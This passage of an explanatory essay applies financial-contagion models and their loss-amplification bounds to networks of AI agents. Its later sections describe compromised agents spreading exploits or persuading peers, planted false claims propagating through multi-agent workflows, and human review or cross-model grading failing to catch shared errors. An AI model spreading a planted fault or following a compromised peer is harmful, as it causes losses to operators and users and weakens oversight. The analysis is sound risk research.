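where h(1) contains the direct losses. The series converges for every shock only if the largest eigenvalue of Λ is below 1 in absolute value. This eigenvalue is the factor by which losses grow per round once they have settled into a steady pattern, and for A and B it is 0.8 or 1.2. Bardoscia and colleagues show that above 1 even a tiny shock grows until at least one bank defaults (it must, of course, reach the part of the network where losses grow).

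The formula then gives an infinite sum, but no bank can lose more than its net worth. A defaulted bank has no further losses to pass on, so Bardoscia and colleagues remove it from the matrix. If the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is below 1, the process stops before every bank fails.

A network can be unsafe even if its eigenvalue is below 1. In the star the eigenvalue is zero, because no loss can return to its source, yet a loss of 5 at the centre destroys all four peripheral nodes. The eigenvalue depends on loops. If A lends to B and B lends to C, it is zero however large the loans are. If C then lends to A, and each loan is 1.2 times the lender's net worth, it rises to 1.2. The review *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) describes how greater integration and diversification can make a stable system unstable, although people usually expect them to make it more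 stable.

The argument behind the ceiling of 1/(1 − β⁺) has a counterpart here. Each unit that bank j loses costs its lenders together an amount equal to j's debts to other banks divided by j's net worth. If the largest such ratio in the system is b⁺, and it is below 1, then

total losses of bank owners ≤ initial losses of bank owners / (1 − b⁺)

This again requires no map of the network, but b⁺ divides a bank's debts to other banks by its net worth, which is much smaller than the total debts used in β⁺. In Glasserman and Young's data for 2010, the 50 largest European banks owed other banks more than three times their net worth on average, so b⁺ is above 1 and the formula gives no limit. If creditors recover part of their claims on a defaulted bank, only the share they lose counts towards the ratio. For a bank that owes other banks 3.2 times its net worth, creditors would have to recover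 more than 69 per cent to bring the ratio below 1.

Bardoscia and colleagues applied DebtRank to 183 listed European banks from 2008 to 2013. They knew only each bank's total lending to other banks and total borrowing from them, so they generated 100 plausible networks for each year. When every bank's outside assets lost 0.5 per cent of their value, contagion multiplied the direct losses by about six during the crisis and by about three in normal times. In 2008 a shock of this size brought losses close to their maximum, but in 2013 the shock had to be five times as large to do so. The banks that could most damage others were also the most vulnerable.

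The multiple shrinks as the shock grows, because a large shock leaves little net worth for later rounds to destroy. The multiple measures bank owners' losses, so it is not comparable with Glasserman and Young's ratio. It also depends heavily on assuming zero recovery.

### A ranking of the models

Visentin and colleagues rank contagion models by how much net worth the banks lose in total. For any network and shock, Rogers and Veraart's model with default costs gives losses at least as large as the Eisenberg–Noe model does, and the version of DebtRank that passes on every loss gives losses at least as large as Rogers and Veraart's model does.

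The proof writes all three models in the same form. A bank's loss is its direct loss plus, for each borrower, its claim multiplied by the share of that claim it writes off. The models differ only in this share. Because of default costs, a failed bank never pays more in Rogers and Veraart's model than in Eisenberg and Noe's, so its creditors write off at least as much. The share written off in DebtRank is never smaller than in Rogers and Veraart's model. A solvent borrower's debts may lose some of their value in DebtRank, but they keep all of it in Rogers and Veraart's model. If a borrower fails, its creditors always lose everything in DebtRank, while in Rogers and Veraart's model they may recover part of their claims. The same comparison holds in every round.

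The second step works only if creditors recover nothing in DebtRank. Visentin and colleagues include a recovery rate when they define the model but leave it out of the proof. In the star, a recovery rate of 90 per cent reverses the ranking.

| Loss of each peripheral node's owners (net worth 5) | Centre loses 5 | Centre loses 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg–Noe | 0 | 5 |
| Rogers–Veraart, creditors recover 50% of assets | 0 | 5 |
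| Capital cushion with η = 0.5 | 0.18 | 5 |
| DebtRank, creditors recover nothing | 5 | 5 |
| DebtRank, creditors recover 90% of their claims | 0.5 | 1 |

The 2012 version of DebtRank has no fixed place in the ranking, because a bank that receives a mild loss before a severe one passes on only the mild one. Total losses can then be smaller than in the Eisenberg–Noe model. But Visentin and colleagues had to construct an unrealistic network to show this, and in their European data the 2012 version always gave larger losses.

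Those data cover the 50 largest listed banks in the EU from the end of 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. For each quarter, Visentin and colleagues generated 1,000 possible networks and reduced the value of all outside assets by 1 per cent. In the Eisenberg–Noe model, contagion added almost nothing to the direct losses, even at the height of the crisis. In Rogers and Veraart's model, it added noticeable losses only in the worst periods, such as early 2009. Under DebtRank, vulnerability rose before the crisis and fell afterwards.

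How much the models differ also depends on the size of the shock. In one network for mid-2010, the models based on default showed no significant additional losses for shocks below 1.5 per cent, because almost no bank failed. Between 1.5 and 3 per cent, their results depended on which well-connected banks failed. Above 3 per cent, all the models gave similar results, because the shock itself caused most banks to fail. The choice of model therefore matters most for small and medium shocks, which are also the most common.

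Visentin and colleagues attribute the differences in losses to how much information is available. If everyone knew all the debts and asset values, and an authority could enforce payments, losses would be as low as in the Eisenberg–Noe model. Uncertainty makes creditors mark down claims on banks that could still pay. This is a plausible reason to collect better data, but their comparison does not test the explanation because they do not model what banks know.

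### Would the losses ever be realised?

After the centre of the star loses 5, it still has 145 to pay debts of 140. If nothing else goes wrong, it pays every peripheral node the full 10 when the loans fall due. DebtRank records a combined loss of 25 for the owners of the five nodes, but full repayment reverses 20 of that.

The extra loss arises because DebtRank lowers the value of the lender's claim but leaves the borrower's debt at face value. *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (2016) defends this on the grounds that the borrower still owes the full amount. But if the borrower repays in full, the lender's loss was temporary, and if not, the final loss depends on how much creditors recover.

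The size of the write-down is also hard to justify. Marking the centre's debts down by half amounts to assuming a 50 per cent probability of default, with creditors recovering nothing. A borrower whose assets exceed its debts by 5 would cost its creditors that much only if it suffered another loss and then lost nearly everything in the default. Visentin and colleagues acknowledge that banks do not mark ordinary interbank loans to market, and they use such loans only as a benchmark. The Basel Committee's two-thirds figure is therefore evidence of revaluation losses on derivatives, but it does not support the rule that DebtRank applies to loans.

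A gentler rule amplifies small losses much less. *Network models of financial systemic risk* describes a family of rules that runs from DebtRank to contagion by default alone. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) considers rules in which small losses have less than proportional effects more realistic. Suppose that A and B mark down their claims of 12 on each other by the square of the share of net worth the other has lost, so that a 10 per cent loss takes 1 per cent off the value of the debt. An initial loss of 1 at bank A then grows only to about 1.12. But if A initially loses more than about 3.9 of its net worth of 10, both banks still fail.

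However, temporary losses can have permanent effects, as in a fire sale. A bank that records such a loss may have to sell assets to meet its capital requirement, or its lenders may withdraw their funding. DebtRank is therefore most useful for identifying banks that would come under pressure if confidence fell. It probably greatly overstates final losses, at least on loans to banks that still have enough assets to repay them.

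### Runs

Creditors keep lending in a revaluation, but in a run they withdraw their money. A bank that has invested that money in long-term loans may be unable to pay them all at once. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model is the standard account of how this can happen to a sound bank. Glasserman and Young note that runs in this model start from a demand for cash, whereas revaluations start from doubts about a borrower's credit.

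Suppose a bank has 20 in cash and 90 in sound long-term loans. It owes 1 to each of 100 depositors, who can withdraw at any time, so its net worth is 10. If it has to sell loans early, it gets only 60 per cent of their value. The cash covers up to 20 withdrawals. With up to 35, the bank can sell some loans and still repay the other depositors later. Beyond that, too few loans remain to repay everyone who waits. If all the depositors withdraw, the bank raises 20 + 54 = 74, and the last 26 in the queue get nothing.

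A depositor who expects the others to stay has no reason to withdraw, but one who expects them to leave should try to withdraw before they do. Either expectation is correct if everyone shares it, so a run is self-fulfilling, and fear that the bank will fail is enough to make it fail.

In the run, the owners lose 10 and the depositors lose 26, although no borrower missed a payment and no asset fell in value beforehand. The bounds limit total losses to a multiple of the initial loss. Here the initial loss is zero, so the bounds cannot cover the total loss of 36. Default costs created the same problem for the two banks that could both fail without any shock.

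The bank's balance sheet, not the initial shock, limits the losses from a run. In the example, the limit is 36, the difference between the loans' value if the bank keeps them and their price in a quick sale. The buyers gain that 36 if the loans are later repaid in full, but if the bank instead raises cash by stopping half-finished projects, the value is lost for good.

Averaging over shocks does not solve the problem either, because both outcomes are possible after the same shock. The expected loss therefore depends on how likely depositors are to panic, which neither balance sheets nor the distribution of shocks determines.

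The bad outcome cannot happen if the bank can pay every depositor even in a full run. For that, the loans in the example would have to fetch at least 89 per cent of their value. A central bank that lent 80 against the loans would also prevent the bad outcome, as would credible deposit insurance, because depositors would no longer gain by leaving first.

### Hoarding cash

Banks can also run on one another. *Complexity, Concentration and Contagion* (Gai, Haldane and Kapadia, 2011) models a network in which banks lend to each other without collateral and also borrow against securities through repos. A repo lender usually lends less than the securities are worth, and the difference is the haircut. If the haircut on securities worth 100 rises from 2 to 10 per cent, a bank that could borrow 98 against them can borrow only 90 and must find 8 elsewhere. It may call in its loans to other banks or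 renew them only for shorter periods. Those banks then do the same to their own borrowers.

This kind of contagion runs from lender to borrower, whereas default losses run from borrower to lender. A high net worth gives the borrowing bank limited protection, because it needs cash at once and its assets may be tied up in long-term loans. Calling in a loan does not in itself reduce anyone's net worth. Losses begin when a bank has to sell assets cheaply to repay, or fails because it cannot repay.

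How far a shortage spreads depends on whether banks call in only what they need. Suppose 100 banks form a ring, and each holds 2 in cash and has lent 20 to the next. Bank 1 suddenly has to pay out 5. It can use its 2 in cash and call in 3 from bank 2, which uses its 2 and calls in 1 from bank 3. Bank 3 can pay this from its cash, so the calls stop at a total of 4.

If every bank that runs short calls in its whole loan instead, bank 1 demands 20 from bank 2. Bank 2 has only 2, so it demands 20 from bank 3, and so on round the ring until bank 100 demands 20 from bank 1. The banks have called in loans worth 2,000 in total, which cancel out. Bank 1 is still 3 short, and the loans that could have brought it cash from its neighbours are gone.

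Gai and colleagues find tipping points of this kind, where a small change in conditions turns a local shortage into a systemic crisis. The location of these points depends on how much liquid wealth banks hold, how much they lend to one another and how large haircuts are. The researchers conclude that more complex and more concentrated networks may be more fragile. They also link the strength of hoarding to banks' uncertainty about the network, so more transparency would help. Larger holdings of liquid assets would also help, especially at the most important lenders.

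The model fits the main events of 2007 and 2008. Unsecured borrowing between banks became much more expensive in August 2007 and again after Lehman's collapse. The supply of loans for longer than one night fell sharply, while banks' deposits at central banks rose steeply. Gai and colleagues describe the result as a star network with central banks at the centre. These events do not test the model precisely, because banks also had good reason to doubt their borrowers' solvency, and the model deliberately leaves out how banks form such judgements.

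A shortage of cash can spread without any loss of value, so the size of the initial loss is a poor predictor of how much help is needed to stop the spread. In the ring, the central bank could have stopped it by lending 3 to bank 1 before bank 1 called in its loan.

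## Does the proof still hold when the nodes are AI agents?

AI agents can owe each other money, as banks do, but they also exchange instructions, answers and program code. Glasserman and Young's proof relies on three properties of bank losses, so whether it applies to AI agents depends on which of these exchanges spreads the failure. First, losses are amounts of money, so the losses of different banks can be added up. Second, a bank's net worth absorbs losses before its creditors bear any. Third, a failing bank passes only part of its shortfall to other banks.

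### Agents that owe each other money

All three properties can hold literally for agents with budgets. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent 100 to spend. The agent buys 90 worth of goods and services on credit, 60 from ordinary suppliers and 30 from two other agents, so its net worth is 10. A fraudster then tricks it into sending him 40. The agent has 60 left to cover debts of 90 and, under the pro rata rule, pays two thirds of each. The company loses 10, the ordinary suppliers 20 and the two agents 10. If no agent in the network owes more than a third of its debts to other agents, no node's depth can exceed 1.5.

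Real agents may not follow the pro rata rule. An agent that pays invoices in full as they arrive leaves the later ones unpaid when its money runs out. If those invoices came from other agents, the whole shortfall stays in the network at that step and the ceiling of 1.5 no longer holds.

The agents may not owe the debts either. The newsletter Shaping Tomorrow (2026) reported in June that Mastercard had enabled Agent Pay, its service for purchases by AI agents. When an agent pays by card, the cardholder normally owes the money to the bank that issued the card. The nodes are then people, companies and banks, and the agent is only a new place for a shock to start. An agent that can spend only what is already in its account owes nothing, so its β is zero. Defaults could cascade among agents only if they supplied one another on credit, and agent payments can become common without that.

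The theorem's condition on the distribution of losses is harder to meet, because someone who gains control of an agent will probably take the whole budget rather than part of it. Suppose every agent in the example has a 1 per cent chance of losing all 100 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is 1, so the condition allows an average excess over net worth of at most 1, but any loss here exceeds net worth by 90. If the condition held, the theorem would limit the amplification ratio to 1.015. Repeating the proof with an excess of 90 gives a limit of 2.35, which is weaker than the ceiling of 1.5 that holds for any single shock.

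### Copied faults

If a bank falls 10 short and owes half its debts to five other banks in equal parts, each of them loses 1. If ten banks shared that half equally, each would lose 0.5. Either way, the bank passes on a total of 5, because its creditors divide a single loss.

When an agent sends a faulty instruction to five others, it keeps the instruction and each recipient gets a complete copy. Suppose each recipient accepts the fault with probability 0.1 and, if it does, instructs five further agents in the same way. One faulty agent then leads on average to 0.5 new ones, and those lead to 0.25 more. The expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With ten recipients instead of five, each faulty agent would lead to one new one on average, and the series would have no finite sum.

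In general, let qᵢⱼ be the probability that agent j accepts a fault from agent i. The expected number of faulty agents that result from one at i is at most uᵢ, where

uᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ qᵢⱼuⱼ

This is the equation for node depth, with acceptance probabilities in place of debt shares. If m⁺ is below 1, uᵢ is at most 1/(1 − m⁺), where m⁺ is the largest number of new faulty agents that any one agent produces on average. Bookkeeping guarantees that a bank's debt shares never add up to more than 1, but agents, like fire sales, have no such limit, so m⁺ can be as large as the number of recipients.

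| Chance that each of five recipients accepts | New faulty agents per faulty agent | Expected total, unlimited hand-offs | Expected total, three hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 0.20 | 1 | no limit | 4 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | no limit | 25 |

A workflow that ends after a fixed number of hand-offs keeps the total finite at any acceptance probability, as the last column shows. The number of agents in existence also limits the total, but that limit stays the same however small the initial fault is, so it does not bound amplification.

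Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, find the threshold at the same point. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, and describe the paper as preliminary and the views as their own. In their model a large population of agents has random links, c per agent on average, and a compromised agent passes the fault along each link with probability q. If cq is below 1, a fault reaches only a few agents, however large the population. If it is above 1, the fault can reach a share S of all agents, where

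S = 1 − exp(−cqS)

At cq = 1.2, S is about 0.31, so a fault in one of 10,000 agents spreads to roughly 3,100 of them with probability 0.31 and otherwise soon dies out. With five links per agent, cq reaches 1.2 when the acceptance probability is 0.24.

Dividing the population into ten isolated groups would cut the largest outbreak from a single fault to a tenth of its size. An attacker who plants one fault in each group can still reach the full 3,100, as Nagaraj and Lee concede. The isolation must also cover every channel through which a fault can spread. A compromised agent may spread a technical exploit to 0.4 others on average and persuade another 0.8 to follow its instructions. Neither route would sustain an outbreak alone, but together they reach 1.2 others per agent, which is enough to sustain one.

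They also model agents that imitate their peers, so that each agent's harm includes a fraction λ of the average harm among the others. Imitation then multiplies average harm by 1/(1 − λ), which doubles it at λ = 0.5. The formula matches the ceiling on node depth, but λ describes behaviour, and no accounting rule keeps it below 1.

### When more links help

Whether extra links make copying worse depends on what limits the sender. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares two cases. In one, every link carries the same exposure to the false claim, so the number of new faulty agents rises in proportion to the number of links. In the other, each sender has a fixed total exposure b, which it splits among its recipients. If every exposed agent accepts the claim with probability q, the growth factor is qb in any network where every agent has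 at least one recipient.

That second result most closely parallels the way banks divide losses. Its proof uses a table of shares in which each sender's entries add up to 1, as they do for a bank that owes money only to other banks. But b can exceed 1. If b is 1.8 and q is two thirds, the factor is 1.2 and the fault spreads. A fixed budget suits agents that must converse with each recipient separately. An agent that broadcasts one message to everybody is closer to the first case, and broadcasting takes very few resources for software.

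Links between agents can spread correct answers as well as errors, whereas a bank's unpaid debts spread only losses. Niu and colleagues calculate how many links agents need for accuracy when each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If 32 agents are each right 65 per cent of the time, independently, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90 per cent of the time. With an exposure of 0.12 per link, 16 links keep the growth factor below 1 only if fewer than about 52 per cent of exposed agents accept a false claim. If a third accept it, networks in which every agent has 16 to 24 links reach 90 per cent accuracy and keep the growth factor below 1. If two thirds accept it, no network can do both, because the 16 links needed for accuracy already push the growth factor above 1.

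The threshold is less sharp in small networks. In simulations with 32 agents and an acceptance rate of one third, a false claim reached at least seven agents in 4.6 per cent of runs with 16 links each, where the growth factor was only 0.64, and in 19.6 per cent of runs with 30 links each, where it was 1.2. The accuracy requirement is probably also too optimistic, because agents often make the same mistakes and a vote cannot correct a mistake that most voters share.

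### What could take the place of net worth?

Nagaraj and Lee test how far the methods that banks use to measure and absorb losses carry over to agents. They start from the formula banks use for credit losses, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the money lost and the amount at risk. Their version for agents is

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

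Reach, also called blast radius, is the number of accounts, records, systems or dollars that an action can affect. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that people fail to detect and repair it in time.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful step with probability 0.001. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such step is 9.5 per cent. Suppose also that the harm is 1,000 per account, and that people notice in time in 80 per cent of cases and can repair 90 per cent of those. Severity is then 280 per account, and with 50 accounts in reach, expected harm is about 1,330. Over 200 steps, the chance of a harmful step rises to 18.1 per cent, slightly less than double, although Nagaraj and Lee describe the growth as more than proportional.

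Multiplying three averages also understates expected harm if the factors rise together. A single attack may make a harmful action more likely, hide it from the people who could repair it, and widen the agent's access. In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, true expected harm is 2.1 times the product of the averages. All the paper's parameters are illustrative, so the example supports the claim that the product is too low, but not the figure of 2.1.

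They argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital, for three reasons. First, capital is measured in the same unit as the losses it covers, but there is no agreed exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a mistaken payment and a breach of the law. Second, a unit of capital offsets a unit of loss wherever it arises, but controls on agents are not interchangeable. Time set aside for human review cannot serve as a backup copy, for example, and each control removes an uncertain fraction of the harm rather than a fixed amount. Third, capital can cover a financial loss after it happens, but no reserve can retrieve stolen data.

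A bond, a sum that an agent's operator deposits and forfeits if the agent causes a loss, is literally capital. A deposit of 10 behind the purchasing agent would absorb losses exactly as its net worth of 10 does. Measuring different kinds of harm in money is also less of a problem than it seems, since courts and insurers regularly put a price on injuries and lost data. Payment compensates the victim without undoing the harm, but the same is true of many losses that companies hold capital against.

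Insurance extends this by pooling the money of many operators, but it also adds a node to the network. If one fault causes claims from many operators in the same week, the insurer may fail, as AIG nearly did in 2008. Neither a bond nor an insurance policy stops a copied fault. Paying the victims leaves the faulty instruction in place at every agent that accepted it, so m⁺ does not change.

Spending limits cap the loss in advance. If the purchasing agent could spend no more than 10 before someone checked its account, and the check stopped further losses, a thief could never take more than the agent's net worth. Its creditors would be safe even if the thief took everything within reach. In the formula for expected harm, the limit reduces reach. Spending limits don't protect data or code, where the equivalent is to restrict what the agent can open or change.

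Human review comes closest to a buffer against copied faults. If each faulty agent produces one new faulty agent on average, and reviewers catch half of all faulty messages, the factor falls from 1 to 0.5 and the expected total is again 2. But unlike a financial buffer, which stops every small loss completely, review lets through some faults of every size. Review also weakens as the number of messages grows. Reviewers who can check only 1,000 of 10,000 daily messages catch at most a tenth of the faults, even if they never make a mistake. The factor is then at least 0.9 and the expected total at least 10.

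Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention works against harm that nobody can undo, meaning that the agent must be unable to take the action at all. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the action. That assumption fits an agent whose owner reads its log the next morning, but not one that must wait for a person's approval before it deletes a database. Their claim that nothing is analogous to capital is therefore convincing for copied faults and for irreversible harm that reviewers see too late, but too strong for money that agents owe.

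### How errors grow or shrink between agents

If agents had something like net worth, they would absorb part of any fault they received. But according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent built on a language model typically accepts flawed input without question and bases its own work on it. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the receiving agent may pass an error on, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The last outcome has no counterpart in the clearing model, where a payment in full never causes the creditor to default.

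In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of workflow, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh, built from three of Alibaba's Qwen models. The workflows answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy across the workflows fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received it. The mesh built from one of the smaller models dropped from 38 to 8 per cent, while a workflow with rounds of feedback dropped only from 34 to 28.

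A single planted error had little effect, which suggests that these workflows absorb much of the damage, although an error may also do little harm because it reached an unimportant agent. The large effect of a shared error does not measure amplification, because it combines the direct damage to each agent with any damage the agents pass on.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict the damage from measurements of individual agents. They estimated how strongly an error in each agent's input changes its output, and combined these responses along the workflow. The calculation resembles the series behind node depth, but it stops at the longest path, so it needs no assumption that errors shrink. For the three models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression that ignored the steps in between. Predictions of the effect's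 size improved much less, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the regression.

The method therefore does not provide a bound, but it ranks vulnerable arrangements well and can guide repairs. In one test, disabling part of the system cut accuracy from 32 to 17 per cent. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent that the method picked out raised accuracy to 31 per cent.

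The most quoted numbers in this field come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with the same tools and a matched computing budget. It reports that teams of separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from logs of what the agents wrote, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often teams failed. A team's failure rate was typically about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

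Confusing the two leads to impossible results. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a theorem that if n agents err independently and any one error spoils the final result, the team fails at most n times as often as a single agent. With four agents that each err 10 per cent of the time, the team fails in 34 per cent of cases, 3.4 times as often. The paper quotes the 17.2 and 4.4 next to this theorem, but Kim and colleagues' teams had at most four agents, so under the theorem they could not have failed 17.2 times as often as a single agent.

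The closest comparison to Glasserman and Young's ratio is between a team whose members work separately and one whose members communicate through a coordinator. Kim and colleagues' success rates imply the following failure rates.

| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator | Coordinator relative to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a simulated game | 43% | 83% | 72% | 0.87 |
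| Repairing software | 48% | 56% | 49% | 0.89 |
| Operating a computer by text commands | 66% | 65% | 72% | 1.11 |

Links between agents reduced failures on planning and software repair. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts, a coordinator cut the failure rate from 65 per cent for a single agent to 37 per cent. Glasserman and Young's ratio cannot fall below 1, because a bank that receives a loss cannot turn it into a gain, but a coordinator can notice a mistake and correct it. The software and command tasks had only 20 instances per combination, so chance may explain part of the differences on those tasks. Every team also had to divide a fixed computing budget, which can cause failures even if no error spreads.

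Voting gives more modest protection. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three copies of an agent that identifies hazards voted on the answer. The vote guarded against the weakest copy but did not clearly outperform the best one.

Niu and colleagues tested copying directly with six instances of grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions. They planted a false claim at one agent and linked each agent to two, four or five others. On average 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours accepted the claim, always a third of those who heard it. The experimenters had largely fixed that share in advance, because they told each agent how reliable its own source and the false report were, and in two of the six positions the agent's own source was the less reliable. The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions.

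The outcome also shows why a growth factor above 1 need not lead to runaway spread. On the 12 questions the researchers followed to the end, the claim reached a third of the other agents when each agent had four links. A fifth link did not increase that share, because the remaining agents had sources good enough to resist the claim. The researchers describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, so it does not estimate how often agents accept false claims in ordinary use.

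More capable models may not lower that rate. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models agree almost completely and correct few errors, while small ones stay more independent, perhaps because the large models' explanations are more persuasive. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the largest model had the highest accuracy before any error, yet its teams lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the same error. It also had more accuracy to lose, and three models from one developer are too few to separate the effect of higher starting accuracy from that of greater conformity.

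## What happens when many AI agents fail from the same cause?

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an error that every agent received did far more damage than an error planted at one agent, and the shared error did not need to spread between agents to do so. Many deployed agents are exposed in the same way because they run on the same language model. A flaw in that model, a bad update, or a prompt that makes it misbehave can affect all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

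### A hundred agents on one model

Suppose 100 companies each run one agent. Every agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day, and each failure causes a loss of 1. If the agents fail independently, one fails per day on average, and five or more fail on about one day in 300. If they all depend on a model that either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the average is still one failure per day, but all 100 agents fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99.

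| Arrangement | Average share of agents failing | Average share failing in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents that fail independently | 1% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 agents that fail independently | 1% | 1.3% |
| 100 agents on ten models that fail independently | 1% | 14.4% |
| Any number of agents on one model | 1% | 100% |

Backups have the same problem. If a company runs three agents that each fail one day in a hundred, and needs only one of them to work, it fails one day in a million when the agents are independent and one day in a hundred when they share a model.

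The amplification ratio does not reflect any of this. The agents pass nothing to one another, so cutting the links between them changes nothing, and the ratio is exactly 1 in every row of the table. Even if the agents owed one another money, Glasserman and Young's limit would be the same whether the shocks were independent or simultaneous. When all the identical banks in the earlier example failed in the same year, the ratio was only 1.0075.

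This classification depends on whether the network includes the model's developer. If it does, a single fault at the developer causes 100 failures one step away, which looks like enormous amplification. If it doesn't, the same fault is one large shock that hits 100 nodes. The second description fits Glasserman and Young's comparison better, because they remove only what the nodes owe one another. A common asset stays in place, as it did in the fire sale, and so does a common model.

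### A floor that more agents cannot lower

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of the last row of the table. In their model, each agent's harm has two parts. One is the agent's own, independent of the others, and averages μ. The other comes from a shared shock, which strikes with probability p and then costs each agent M on average. They measure risk by averaging the harm per agent over the worst cases, for example the worst 5 per cent. Risk managers call this expected shortfall, though it has nothing to do with a node's unpaid debts. As the number of agents grows, it approaches

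floor = M p / (1 − τ) + μ

where 1 − τ is the fraction of cases that counts as worst.

With M = 1, p = 3 per cent and μ = 0.15, the floor for the worst 5 per cent of cases is 0.75 per agent, against an average harm of 0.18. The shock occurs in 3 of every 100 cases, all of them among the worst 5, so the shared harm averages 3/5 over those worst cases. The agents' own harm adds its usual 0.15, because it averages out when there are many agents. The floor is per agent, so the total harm keeps growing with the number of agents.

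Even a small shared cause of failure dominates the worst cases. Suppose the model causes only a tenth of the failures in the earlier example, so that it fails for all agents at once with probability 0.1 per cent and each agent also fails independently with probability 0.9 per cent. Each agent still fails about 1 per cent of the time, but in the worst 1 per cent of cases, an average of at least 10.8 per cent of the agents fail, however many there are.

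The theorem requires the agents' own harms to be independent and the shock to be no more likely than the fraction of cases counted as worst. It also holds M and p fixed, and the floor changes if they do. Testing a model before release can lower p, and restricting what agents may do can lower M. If the shock reaches only half the agents, its contribution to the floor halves.

A staged release limits how many agents a faulty update reaches at first. In Nagaraj and Lee's example of irreversible harm, a shared shock makes each exposed agent take a destructive action with probability 0.5, compared with 0.01 otherwise. The floor is 0.304 if every agent is exposed, but 0.039 if only a tenth have received the faulty update. Staging helps only if someone notices the fault before the rest receive the update, and it does not help against an old flaw that an attacker has just discovered.

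Treating p as fixed is also harder when there is an attacker. Nagaraj and Lee point out that what an attacker gains by breaking a shared model can grow with the number of agents that use it, while the effort needed to find the flaw stays the same. The floor then rises as more agents adopt the model.

Using different models does not always remove the floor. Nagaraj and Lee construct a case where no two agents share a model, but each agent copies 10 per cent of its peers' average harm in normal times and 60 per cent under stress. When stress occurs in 3 per cent of cases, harm averages 0.173 overall, but 0.292 in the worst 5 per cent of cases for any large number of agents. They call the assumption that copying increases under stress a conjecture.

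These parameters are also illustrative. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, close to the calculated floor of 0.75. This checks the algebra but is not evidence about real agents. Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating the parameters from real deployments as the central open problem.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

In the table, spreading 100 agents over ten models cut the worst-case share from 100 to 14.4 per cent. But at least one of the ten models fails on nearly 10 per cent of days, up from 1 per cent with a single model. The lower worst-case share depends on the models failing independently.

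The evidence so far suggests that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

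Models from the same company, of similar size or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for those factors. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

Random choice is a weak standard, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models with a baseline estimated from how often the remaining models choose the same wrong answer. This is better for detecting whether two particular models are unusually alike. It is less useful for judging the risk of joint failure, because a question that misleads every model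 is itself a common cause, and the baseline counts the resulting shared errors as expected.

The 2026 work also accounts for how often two models are wrong on the same question, which Kim, Garg and colleagues' 60 per cent figure does not. It divides the number of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 per cent of questions and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60 per cent of the time. The measure is about 7 per cent if they miss questions independently and 60 per cent if they always miss the same ones.

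According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models in one comparison failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Even if each model had missed 70 per cent of the questions, independently of the others, the chance that all 37 would miss even one question together would have been about 2 per cent. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. The difficulty of the questions explains some of this overlap, and mistakes in the answer key may explain some too.

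Shared mistakes also weaken review by a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues had leading models grade one another's answers. Each tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same one.

These leaderboards cover models from 2025 or earlier. A multiple-choice exam also differs from an agent's work, where two agents can both cause harm through different mistakes. The results therefore don't give the probability that agents built on these models will fail together, but they do make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

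### Monoculture

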